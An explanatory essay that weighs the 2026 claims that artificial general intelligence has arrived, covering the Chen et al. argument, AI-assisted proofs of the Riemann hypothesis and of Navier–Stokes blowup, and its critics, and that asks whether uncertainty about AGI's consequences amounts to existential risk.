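# Whether artificial general intelligence has been achieved, and whether uncertainty about its consequences is an existential risk

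## What the two questions are and how they connect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how many tasks a system must master and whether it must equal an average adult or an expert. For decades the term referred to a distant goal. In 2026 company leaders and some academics said AGI had arrived, and other researchers denied it.

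A separate dispute is about what such a technology will do. Nobody can say with confidence, and some people think this uncertainty is itself a reason to fear human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics respond that uncertainty about what will happen is not evidence that the worst will happen.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in early September 2026 that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). On 22 November, Elon Musk said that superintelligence, or AI far beyond the best humans, had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). No generally accepted test can confirm or refute such a claim (AGI Society, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*).

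### From Turing's question to a company goal

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened the modern discussion by asking whether machines can think. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that settling this from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would turn it into an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

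The messages are typed to separate intellectual from physical capacities, so that a machine isn't penalized for having no face or hands. Definitions of AGI that refer to "cognitive tasks" make the same distinction, which still causes disagreement because some people who deny that AGI has arrived point to robots and driving.

Turing also made two forecasts. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He called the original question too meaningless to discuss, but he expected the use of words to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A claim in 2026 that AGI has arrived may therefore reflect a change in what machines can do or in how people use words.

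The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious. Gubrud worried that once arms production ran without people, rival states of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to start building weapons first, and perhaps to strike first.

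Gubrud's paper did not spread the term. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel gives this account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and says he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. He and Pennachin had two reasons to avoid "strong AI", the term the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess machine as good as IBM's Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

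Goertzel did not especially like the new name either. He points out that no real intelligence is totally general, because every system will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Much of the 2026 dispute depends on these two weaknesses in the name.

In the 1990s, when the field had lost funding and confidence, anyone who talked of building thinking machines was seen as a crank, Goertzel told the journalist George Musser. The term has since steered trillions of dollars of investment, Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Legg later co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which launched in 2015, adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted by Mind Matters. Legg still speaks of AGI as a future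 development. In late November 2026 he raised his probability that it will appear by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reported.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one or a few kinds of task. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but cannot write a letter. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

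Musser describes how general a system is and how well it performs as two separate dimensions, so narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence don't fall on a single scale. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text by predicting the next word) were general but not very good. On this view, a system can be general long before it is impressive, so some people date AGI to several years ago. One of them, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Two people can therefore agree on everything that present systems can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI is here.

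Musk's claim of November 2026 used the higher term, superintelligence. He was responding to a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's report on the exchange, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), noted that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold.

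Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Gubrud described this process in 1997 and connected it with the writer Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity", an acceleration of progress beyond which nobody can predict what will happen. The idea that people cannot foresee the consequences of AGI is therefore about as old as the term "AGI".

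The terms "frontier model" and "benchmark" come up constantly in both disputes. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which prompted the September claims. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to infer the goal and plan its actions.

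A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task or test. Changing the harness can greatly change a score. The AGI Society cites scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 of 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. It is separate from ability, so a very capable system may be badly aligned.

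### Existential risk, credence and deep uncertainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard notion of existential risk in a 2002 paper, defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defined it more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover more than extinction, including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. They exclude disasters that humanity recovers from, even very great ones such as the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more. By the same standard, a loss of control over AI is existential only if people can never regain it.

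A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow would pay up to roughly ten pence for a ticket worth a pound if it rains. Credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 1. Because a credence measures a person's belief given their evidence, someone can have a credence in an event that has never happened before, and two well-informed people can have different credences in the same claim.

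In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where the odds are known and "uncertainty" for those where they aren't. Champagne makers face risk, because they lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory faces uncertainty, because the decision is nearly unique and past cases can't supply the odds. *Deep uncertainty* is the usual name today for uncertainty with no agreed probabilities and perhaps not even a full list of outcomes.

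Many decision theorists hold that a rational person can always assign some credence to a claim, however thin the evidence. Another view is that any single number is arbitrary under deep uncertainty, and that it is more honest to give a wide range or no estimate at all. Anyone who infers a probability of disaster from ignorance about AGI has to take a position on this disagreement.

### The argument in five steps

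The case for treating uncertainty about AGI as a danger in itself runs as follows:

1. AGI is here or near.
2. Nobody can foresee its consequences.
3. Some of the possible consequences are irreversible catastrophes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
4. The credence in these catastrophes is therefore not negligible.
5. So AGI is an existential risk.

OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement comes close to steps two and three. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes in *The AGI Mythology*, the company wrote that the benefit of human-level AI was hard to fathom and that the damage from building or using it incorrectly was equally hard to imagine. On its face, this is as much a reason for hope as for fear. Irreversibility is supposed to make fear the stronger response, because people can still collect a delayed benefit but cannot undo an extinction. The AI Now Institute,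 a critic of the industry, objects to the first step, reading the passage as a sign that enthusiasts and alarmists together sustain a picture of AI with supreme powers.

The inference in step four is arguably the weakest part of the argument. We can't determine how strongly to believe in an outcome just from the fact that it is possible and nobody can rule it out. The steps also don't give a figure for "negligible". Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about one in a million, yet governments still pay astronomers to look for asteroids. The conclusion is nearly trivial if any credence above zero makes something an existential risk, but if the credence has to be large enough to change what governments and companies do, someone must show that it is.

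People can also reach a high credence in catastrophe without relying on step two. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as A News reported in *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). Wang names a mechanism and predicts its result. Anyone confident of that prediction denies that the consequences are unforeseeable, at least in the respect that matters most.

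A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on arrival. Let A be the claim that AGI arrives in some period, and C the claim that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The credence in C is

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A),

where P(C | A) is the credence in catastrophe on the supposition that AGI arrives. Take, purely for illustration, 0.9 for arrival and 0.01 for catastrophe given arrival. The product is 0.009. If everyone then agreed that AGI was already here, P(A) would become 1 and the product 0.01, which is hardly a change. For someone who began with a credence of only 0.1 in arrival, the same news would multiply the result by ten.

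This assumes that "AGI" keeps one meaning throughout, which it often does not. If the definition is loose enough that the language models of 2023 met it, step one is easy to grant, but then people have lived with AGI for some years and its consequences are partly known. Steps two to four are stronger under a definition like Gubrud's, which requires AI that can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military task, but step one is then much harder to defend. The argument is invalid if it uses the loose definition for step one and the demanding one for the rest.

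### Why neither answer settles the other

In 1950, Turing described an objection to his view that confuses the two questions. The "Heads in the Sand" objection says that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing thought this called for consolation more than refutation. How bad a thing would be has no bearing on whether it exists. It is just as poor to infer that a system is not dangerous because it is not AGI, though that mistake may be harder to notice.

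A system could be an AGI and still be harmless. The definition allows for one that equals a competent adult at every cognitive task, pursues what its users intend, and runs on a few machines that its operators can switch off. Humans have general intelligence too, and hardly any of them could threaten the species alone. Gubrud would have warned against taking much comfort from that comparison, because software doesn't tire and can be copied without twenty years of schooling, so a system that reproduces human intelligence would probably surpass it. This suggests that a harmless AGI, though a coherent idea, would take some care to arrange.

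A system could also be dangerous without being AGI. Wang and LeCun wrote on the same day about the same mathematical result, and both could be right. LeCun complained that AI still cannot drive in all conditions or handle physical tasks as well as an eight-year-old. Wang's fear depends only on AI becoming very good at AI research, which does not require driving. The day after Astra's launch, the education writer Stefan Bauschard made a similar point about schools in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). He wrote that Astra did not prove AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had. But he argued that a system could upset the assumptions on which schooling rests without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI.

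## The case that AGI has been achieved

The fullest academic argument that AGI is already here is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). It appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results that prompted Musk's claim. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, who are philosophers, wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, and Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist. *Nature* invited it as a comment, so it is an opinion piece and not a peer-reviewed study.

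The authors informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it.

### What general intelligence does not require

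In much of the comment, the authors reject requirements for general intelligence that they think people have wrongly added. Erika Johnson, who described the work for the University of California, lists four. General intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes and have gaps even in their own subjects. It doesn't have to be universal, because no person can do every cognitive task. It doesn't have to resemble human thought, because the brain is only one possible design. And it doesn't have to exceed human ability, because that would be superintelligence.

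Chen and colleagues test most of these proposed requirements by applying them to individual humans, and drop any that ordinary people fail. They write that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, though at different levels and with different strengths. This method works well against the requirements of perfection and universality, but it can't rule out human likeness, because every human meets that requirement. For that one, they imagine cases such as an alien or an oracle that answers any question, and ask whether we would call them intelligent.

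Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at an academic olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that frontier models had already reached the first two tiers by February 2026. They don't think AGI requires the third, which very few humans reach.

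Chen and colleagues' evidence for the expert tier includes gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models proved with leading mathematicians, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments supported. For the first tier, they rely on a version of the Turing test.

### The Turing-test experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran that experiment at UC San Diego and reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment.) The interrogators were undergraduates and paid online participants. Each exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right 27 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent limit in Turing's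 forecast.

GPT-4.5 achieved that figure when instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, interrogators took it for the human in only 36 per cent of games. The games also lasted only five minutes, and the interrogators had no special training in detecting machines.

The 73 per cent is also odd because interrogators who could not tell the two apart would have picked the machine as the human about half the time. They did much worse than chance, which suggests that the model matched their idea of how a person chats better than the people did. That is an achievement of a sort, but it is evidence of conversational skill, not of whether the model could plan a project or learn a trade. Chen and colleagues place the result in their lowest tier, which seems right.

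### The argument, step by step

We can set the argument out as follows:

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. People attribute it to one another on the evidence of behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. The same evidence should count equally for a machine, unless the machine differs from humans in a way that bears on intelligence.
4. Current large language models (LLMs) supply this evidence in many fields, and more of it than we ask of one another.
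5. The known differences between LLMs and humans, such as the lack of a body, don't bear on intelligence.
6. So current LLMs have general intelligence, insofar as individual humans do.

The paper assumes the first premise. It mentions the view that nobody, humans included, has general intelligence, but sets it aside as too far from the usual debate about AI. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", comes close to that view when he remarks that no real intelligence is totally general, so he might not accept even the first premise.

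The argument is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. The premises support the conclusion but don't make it certain. If a stranger discusses medieval history, repairs a bicycle and solves an unfamiliar puzzle, the best explanation is that she is intelligent. The alternative, that she memorised every answer beforehand, becomes harder to believe with each new question. Chen and colleagues think LLMs have now answered enough new questions for the same reasoning to apply.

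Most of the dispute is about the third and fifth premises. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in a comment at Daily Nous that knowing how a system came to behave as it does can change the best explanation of its behaviour. Defenders of the argument have to show that the differences people usually point to are irrelevant.

### Replies to objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The best known is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models keep solving new problems, and that critics then say the problems weren't new enough. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The charge is fair against critics who change their standard after a model meets it, but not against those who named a task years ago that no machine has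 yet done.

A second objection is that LLMs lack agency. The authors grant that the models don't form their own goals, and that even coding agents usually act only after a user starts a task. But they compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers whenever somebody asks. They argue that it would count as intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. The example shows that something can be intelligent while doing nothing unprompted. It is less clear that the oracle would be *generally* intelligent, since working out what to do without an assigned task might be one of the cognitive tasks in their definition.

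The reply on embodiment has a similar gap. Critics say that general intelligence needs a body with which to act and get feedback. Chen and colleagues answer that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he could communicate only through text and synthesized speech. Requiring a body, they argue, would be a bias in favour of humans. But they define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, as Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on the Daily Nous post, and some of those tasks involve moving about. They could reply that their definition requires only "almost all" tasks, or that it covers only "cognitive" ones. Either reply depends on their choice of definition, and someone who chooses a different one hasn't made a factual mistake.

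They also discuss the objection that a child can pick up a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs vast amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but learning an unfamiliar game quickly is also a cognitive task, and a slow learner is worse at it. I think this is the weakest of the four replies, at least as an answer to people who regard quick learning as the core of intelligence.

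Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who dates AGI to several years ago, made a related case with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared LLMs to the ENIAC of 1945, which people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer although it was slow and unreliable. Later computers were far better, but they were still the same kind of machine. On this view, present models can be general despite their faults, and future systems will improve on AGI rather than be the first to achieve it.

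### What the company leaders claimed

Company leaders have made the claim with much less argument. In March 2026, Lex Fridman suggested a test for AGI to Jensen Huang of Nvidia on his podcast: an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He then noted that Fridman hadn't asked for the company to last, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang was reading Fridman's definition generously, since a company that made one popular app and went bankrupt a few months later could meet it. In early September he declared outright that AGI had arrived.

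Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier models run on. Its customers will find it easier to justify buying more chips if they believe their spending has already produced AGI.

Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells access to GPT-6 Astra, also linked the model with the term "AGI" in September. OpenAI itself did not officially do so, as Bauschard noted the day after the launch.

Musk went further than either on 22 November and said that superintelligence had arrived. He was praising a rival's model, since his own AI business competes with Anthropic, but he still gains if investors believe that AI has become this powerful. His claim is also hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of superintelligence, which covers nearly every cognitive field, because he was responding to a proof in just one.

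Because of these interests, a chief executive's word adds little to the evidence, though the claims may still be true. The proofs therefore deserve more attention than the announcements.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about ninety years mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations goes to infinity within a finite time. Real water can't do this, so a blowup would show that the equations stop describing the flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, including this one.

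On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents running an internal model had proved that a blowup can happen. In their construction the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that two of the four routes to the prize in Clay's official problem statement allow such a force. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

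Accounts differ on how much people contributed. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the agents took 88 hours and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not supply expert ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, and notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this.

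Credit for the proof is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on the fluid problem in a personal capacity, had released AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts, some of which they had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of that work before the two men released it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI later credited both men for concurrent work and offered to recognise their priority on one related problem. If the agents did start from other people's ideas, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the agents can do alone.

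OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Anyone with enough computing power can test it. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed this proof as confidently as the later Riemann proof, according to a BBC report summarised in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

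In a 79-page paper of 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge make the stronger claim that a blowup can happen even when no outside force acts on the fluid. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they have not released, so nobody outside the team can fully check the claim.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made a much bigger announcement on the same day. Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number, but the true count differs from the estimate. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the size of this error with a function now called zeta. His hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function (the inputs for which it gives zero), apart from those at the negative even numbers, have a real part of one-half. If so, the error is as small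 as possible. Computers had checked trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could not prove the hypothesis.

Alpöge wrote in a four-page note that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", using an internal version of Anthropic's model. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October and the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November. The next day, the method also gave a more general version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

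According to the note, Alpöge chose the direction, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be and supplying the crucial later steps, and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". He admits in a footnote that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

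According to Anthropic, Claude had tried the problem a few months earlier and failed, although it produced a new partial result about the zeros. The change over one summer and autumn is striking, though an expert guided the successful attempt.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no ordinary written proof. The figure of 250,000 pages in many news reports was a joke, for which Alpöge has since apologised. Datta (2026) writes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has reportedly cut the code to some 76,000 lines and found it correct. Most of the original code may therefore be padding.

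Lean can check a proof that nobody has read, because its kernel, a small program at its centre, applies the rules of logic to every step. An LLM, by contrast, can produce text that sounds plausible and confident but is wrong. Even with Lean, the kernel could contain a bug, and the code could prove something other than the famous hypothesis or include the hypothesis as a hidden assumption. People had to rule out each possibility separately.

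On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, endorsed a joint statement on the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement as certifying "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the library's existing definition of the hypothesis. The checkers also ran the proof through several programs written by different people in different languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

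Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file himself and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions. Two of the independent proof checkers he ran accepted it, one in under half an hour and the other in just over three minutes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. An error in the logic now looks very unlikely.

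The Clay Institute has not awarded its prize, mostly because its rules normally require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two further years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. These rules would apply to any proof, including one by a human, though some reports treat the missing prize as a sign that the proof is in doubt. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, has pointed out that the rules are older than modern AI. He called the announcement historically significant, but the institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the money. In early December it moved the problem on its website from "Unsolved" to "Active problems", according to a later HeadTopics summary, which wrongly credits the proof to Michael Atiyah.

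### Whether AI has reached the third tier

These results came after Chen and colleagues published their comment. Judged by difficulty, the Riemann proof surely meets the superhuman tier, since generations of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to find one. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had already been astonished in October, when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

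But "revolutionary" usually means changing how people think about a subject, as Darwin did, and not just doing something difficult. Most mathematicians already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and many published theorems assume it. The proof could therefore change the subject only through new ideas, and nobody yet understands it well enough to say how many it contains. Keating found that OpenAI's weaker result relied largely on things people had toyed with but not managed to put together, but the full proof struck him at first glance as quite different. Other early readers say that one of its core ideas is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of results about simpler number systems, to the whole numbers. That would make the proof a brilliant use of an existing plan.

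The mathematician Eugenia Cheng denies that this kind of proof is mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a fine achievement in helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering. This is a good objection if the point of mathematics is human understanding, but it doesn't show that the machine is any less capable, since in her comparison the helicopter still reaches the summit.

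A harder problem for the third tier is determining how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge chose the approach and found the substitute for Stepanov's technique, and no one knows whether Claude would have succeeded without him. The Navier–Stokes agents seem to have had less expert help, but the dispute over the drafts leaves some doubt about that. A cautious conclusion is that people and AI systems together have produced breakthroughs of the required difficulty, but that we can't yet credit one to an AI system alone.

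The proofs may matter more for the expert tier and for the argument that LLMs are only parrots. No model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because none existed. Claude may have recombined existing ideas, but most human mathematicians also work that way. The prediction that LLMs must fail on truly new problems is now very hard to defend for mathematics.

A system using Lean can check at once whether each step of a proof is valid, so thousands of agents can try, fail and correct themselves for days without human help. In other fields, feedback can be slow or absent. A biologist may wait months for an experimental result, and a manager may never learn whether a decision was right. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show how well the same systems would do where their work can't be checked so easily. This is a small problem for Chen and colleagues,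 whose case for generality depends on competent performance across many fields, but a much larger one for Musk's claim, which rests on one spectacular result.

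## The case that AGI has not been achieved

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus grant that language models score well on many tests and have solved some open problems in mathematics, but deny that this amounts to general intelligence. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist, Capraro studies human behaviour, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models. The essay expands their short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, and they wrote it months before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's proofs.

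### Performance and competence

Their main point is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. It doesn't follow that pigeons can reason about people. Similarly, we can't tell from a model's correct answer whether the model can notice its own errors or handle changes to the problem.

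Developers also have an incentive to train models on material that resembles the tests. A model trained on nearly identical questions may do badly on slightly different ones. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite medical AI models, some of which still answered correctly when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the cases. Correct answers without key information raise doubts about what the models based them on.

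The essay's most direct evidence is an experiment that Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, reported in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025). They gave six language models the text of 2,286 news homepages and had them label each outlet reliable or unreliable. They then compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against written criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets it rated unreliable, but two also labelled about a third of the reliable outlets unreliable.

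The researchers then gave the models only the web addresses, without the homepages. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines what share of the outlets of a given kind a model finds with how often its labels are right. The score for Google's Gemini fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and the score for OpenAI's GPT from 0.79 to 0.77. This suggests that the models were largely recalling each outlet's reputation rather than assessing the page's content.

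In a second experiment, 50 people in Rome and a group of Gemini agents followed the same procedure for 27 Italian outlets. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents also gave weight to whether an outlet disclosed its owners, which the people often ranked last. The people gave more weight to tone and good writing.

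The people and the agents did judge differently, but the difference doesn't favour the people. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and Loru and colleagues note that the agents' attention to ownership was closer to the practice of professional fact-checkers. The agents also had a serious fault, since they rejected 77 per cent of the outlets that the people trusted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that only the people were exercising judgement.

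Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that the human raters often withheld judgement or lowered their confidence when evidence was thin, while the models stayed confident. That would be a more telling difference. But Loru and colleagues' results concern verdicts and the ranking of criteria, and each participant had to choose one of two labels in the end and so could not withhold judgement.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and three somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Some comments carried a label saying whether a human or an AI had written them. The labels were a superficial cue, and they biased the people more than the models.

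The best reply to the whole argument is Chen and colleagues' point that we judge people by their behaviour too. Critics can sensibly answer that we should then look at behaviour that is better evidence, such as how a system copes with problems unlike any it has met. But that changes their claim from one about hidden processes to one about performance, which new results can overturn.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the solutions that models had found to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that some of the problems had stayed open because few people cared about them and, citing Terence Tao, that the models had mostly searched through and recombined known techniques. The first objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians care about. But the objection about recombination may still hold, as may the complaint that models depend on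 people to set their tasks and correct their course, since it isn't clear how new the proof's ideas are or how far Claude would have got without Levent Alpöge.

### Driving, bodies and memory

Yann LeCun's objection of 22 November rests on things that AI cannot do, not on hidden processes. He cited the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours and the eight-year-old whom no robot can match. NDTV (2026) also quotes him as saying that Musk has "billions of hours of training data" for driving. He thought a comparison with cats would be even more embarrassing.

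One complaint in the driving example is that "level-5" cars, which could drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person could, don't exist. A reader replied that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. That is true, but those cars work only in certain areas, so they aren't level 5.

The other complaint is about *sample efficiency*, or how much a learner gets out of each example. Another reader objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a good point, because a teenager arrives at the first driving lesson already knowing how objects move and how pedestrians behave. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, a ten-thousandth of a billion. The evolution of the brain could also count as part of the teenager's training, though nobody knows how to measure that in hours.

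LeCun was answering a claim about superintelligence, not AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales raised a similar objection about AGI itself after Astra's release. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a prediction rather than a test result, and even if he is right, a few such failures wouldn't refute Chen and colleagues, who only require a system to do *almost* all the cognitive tasks humans can do.

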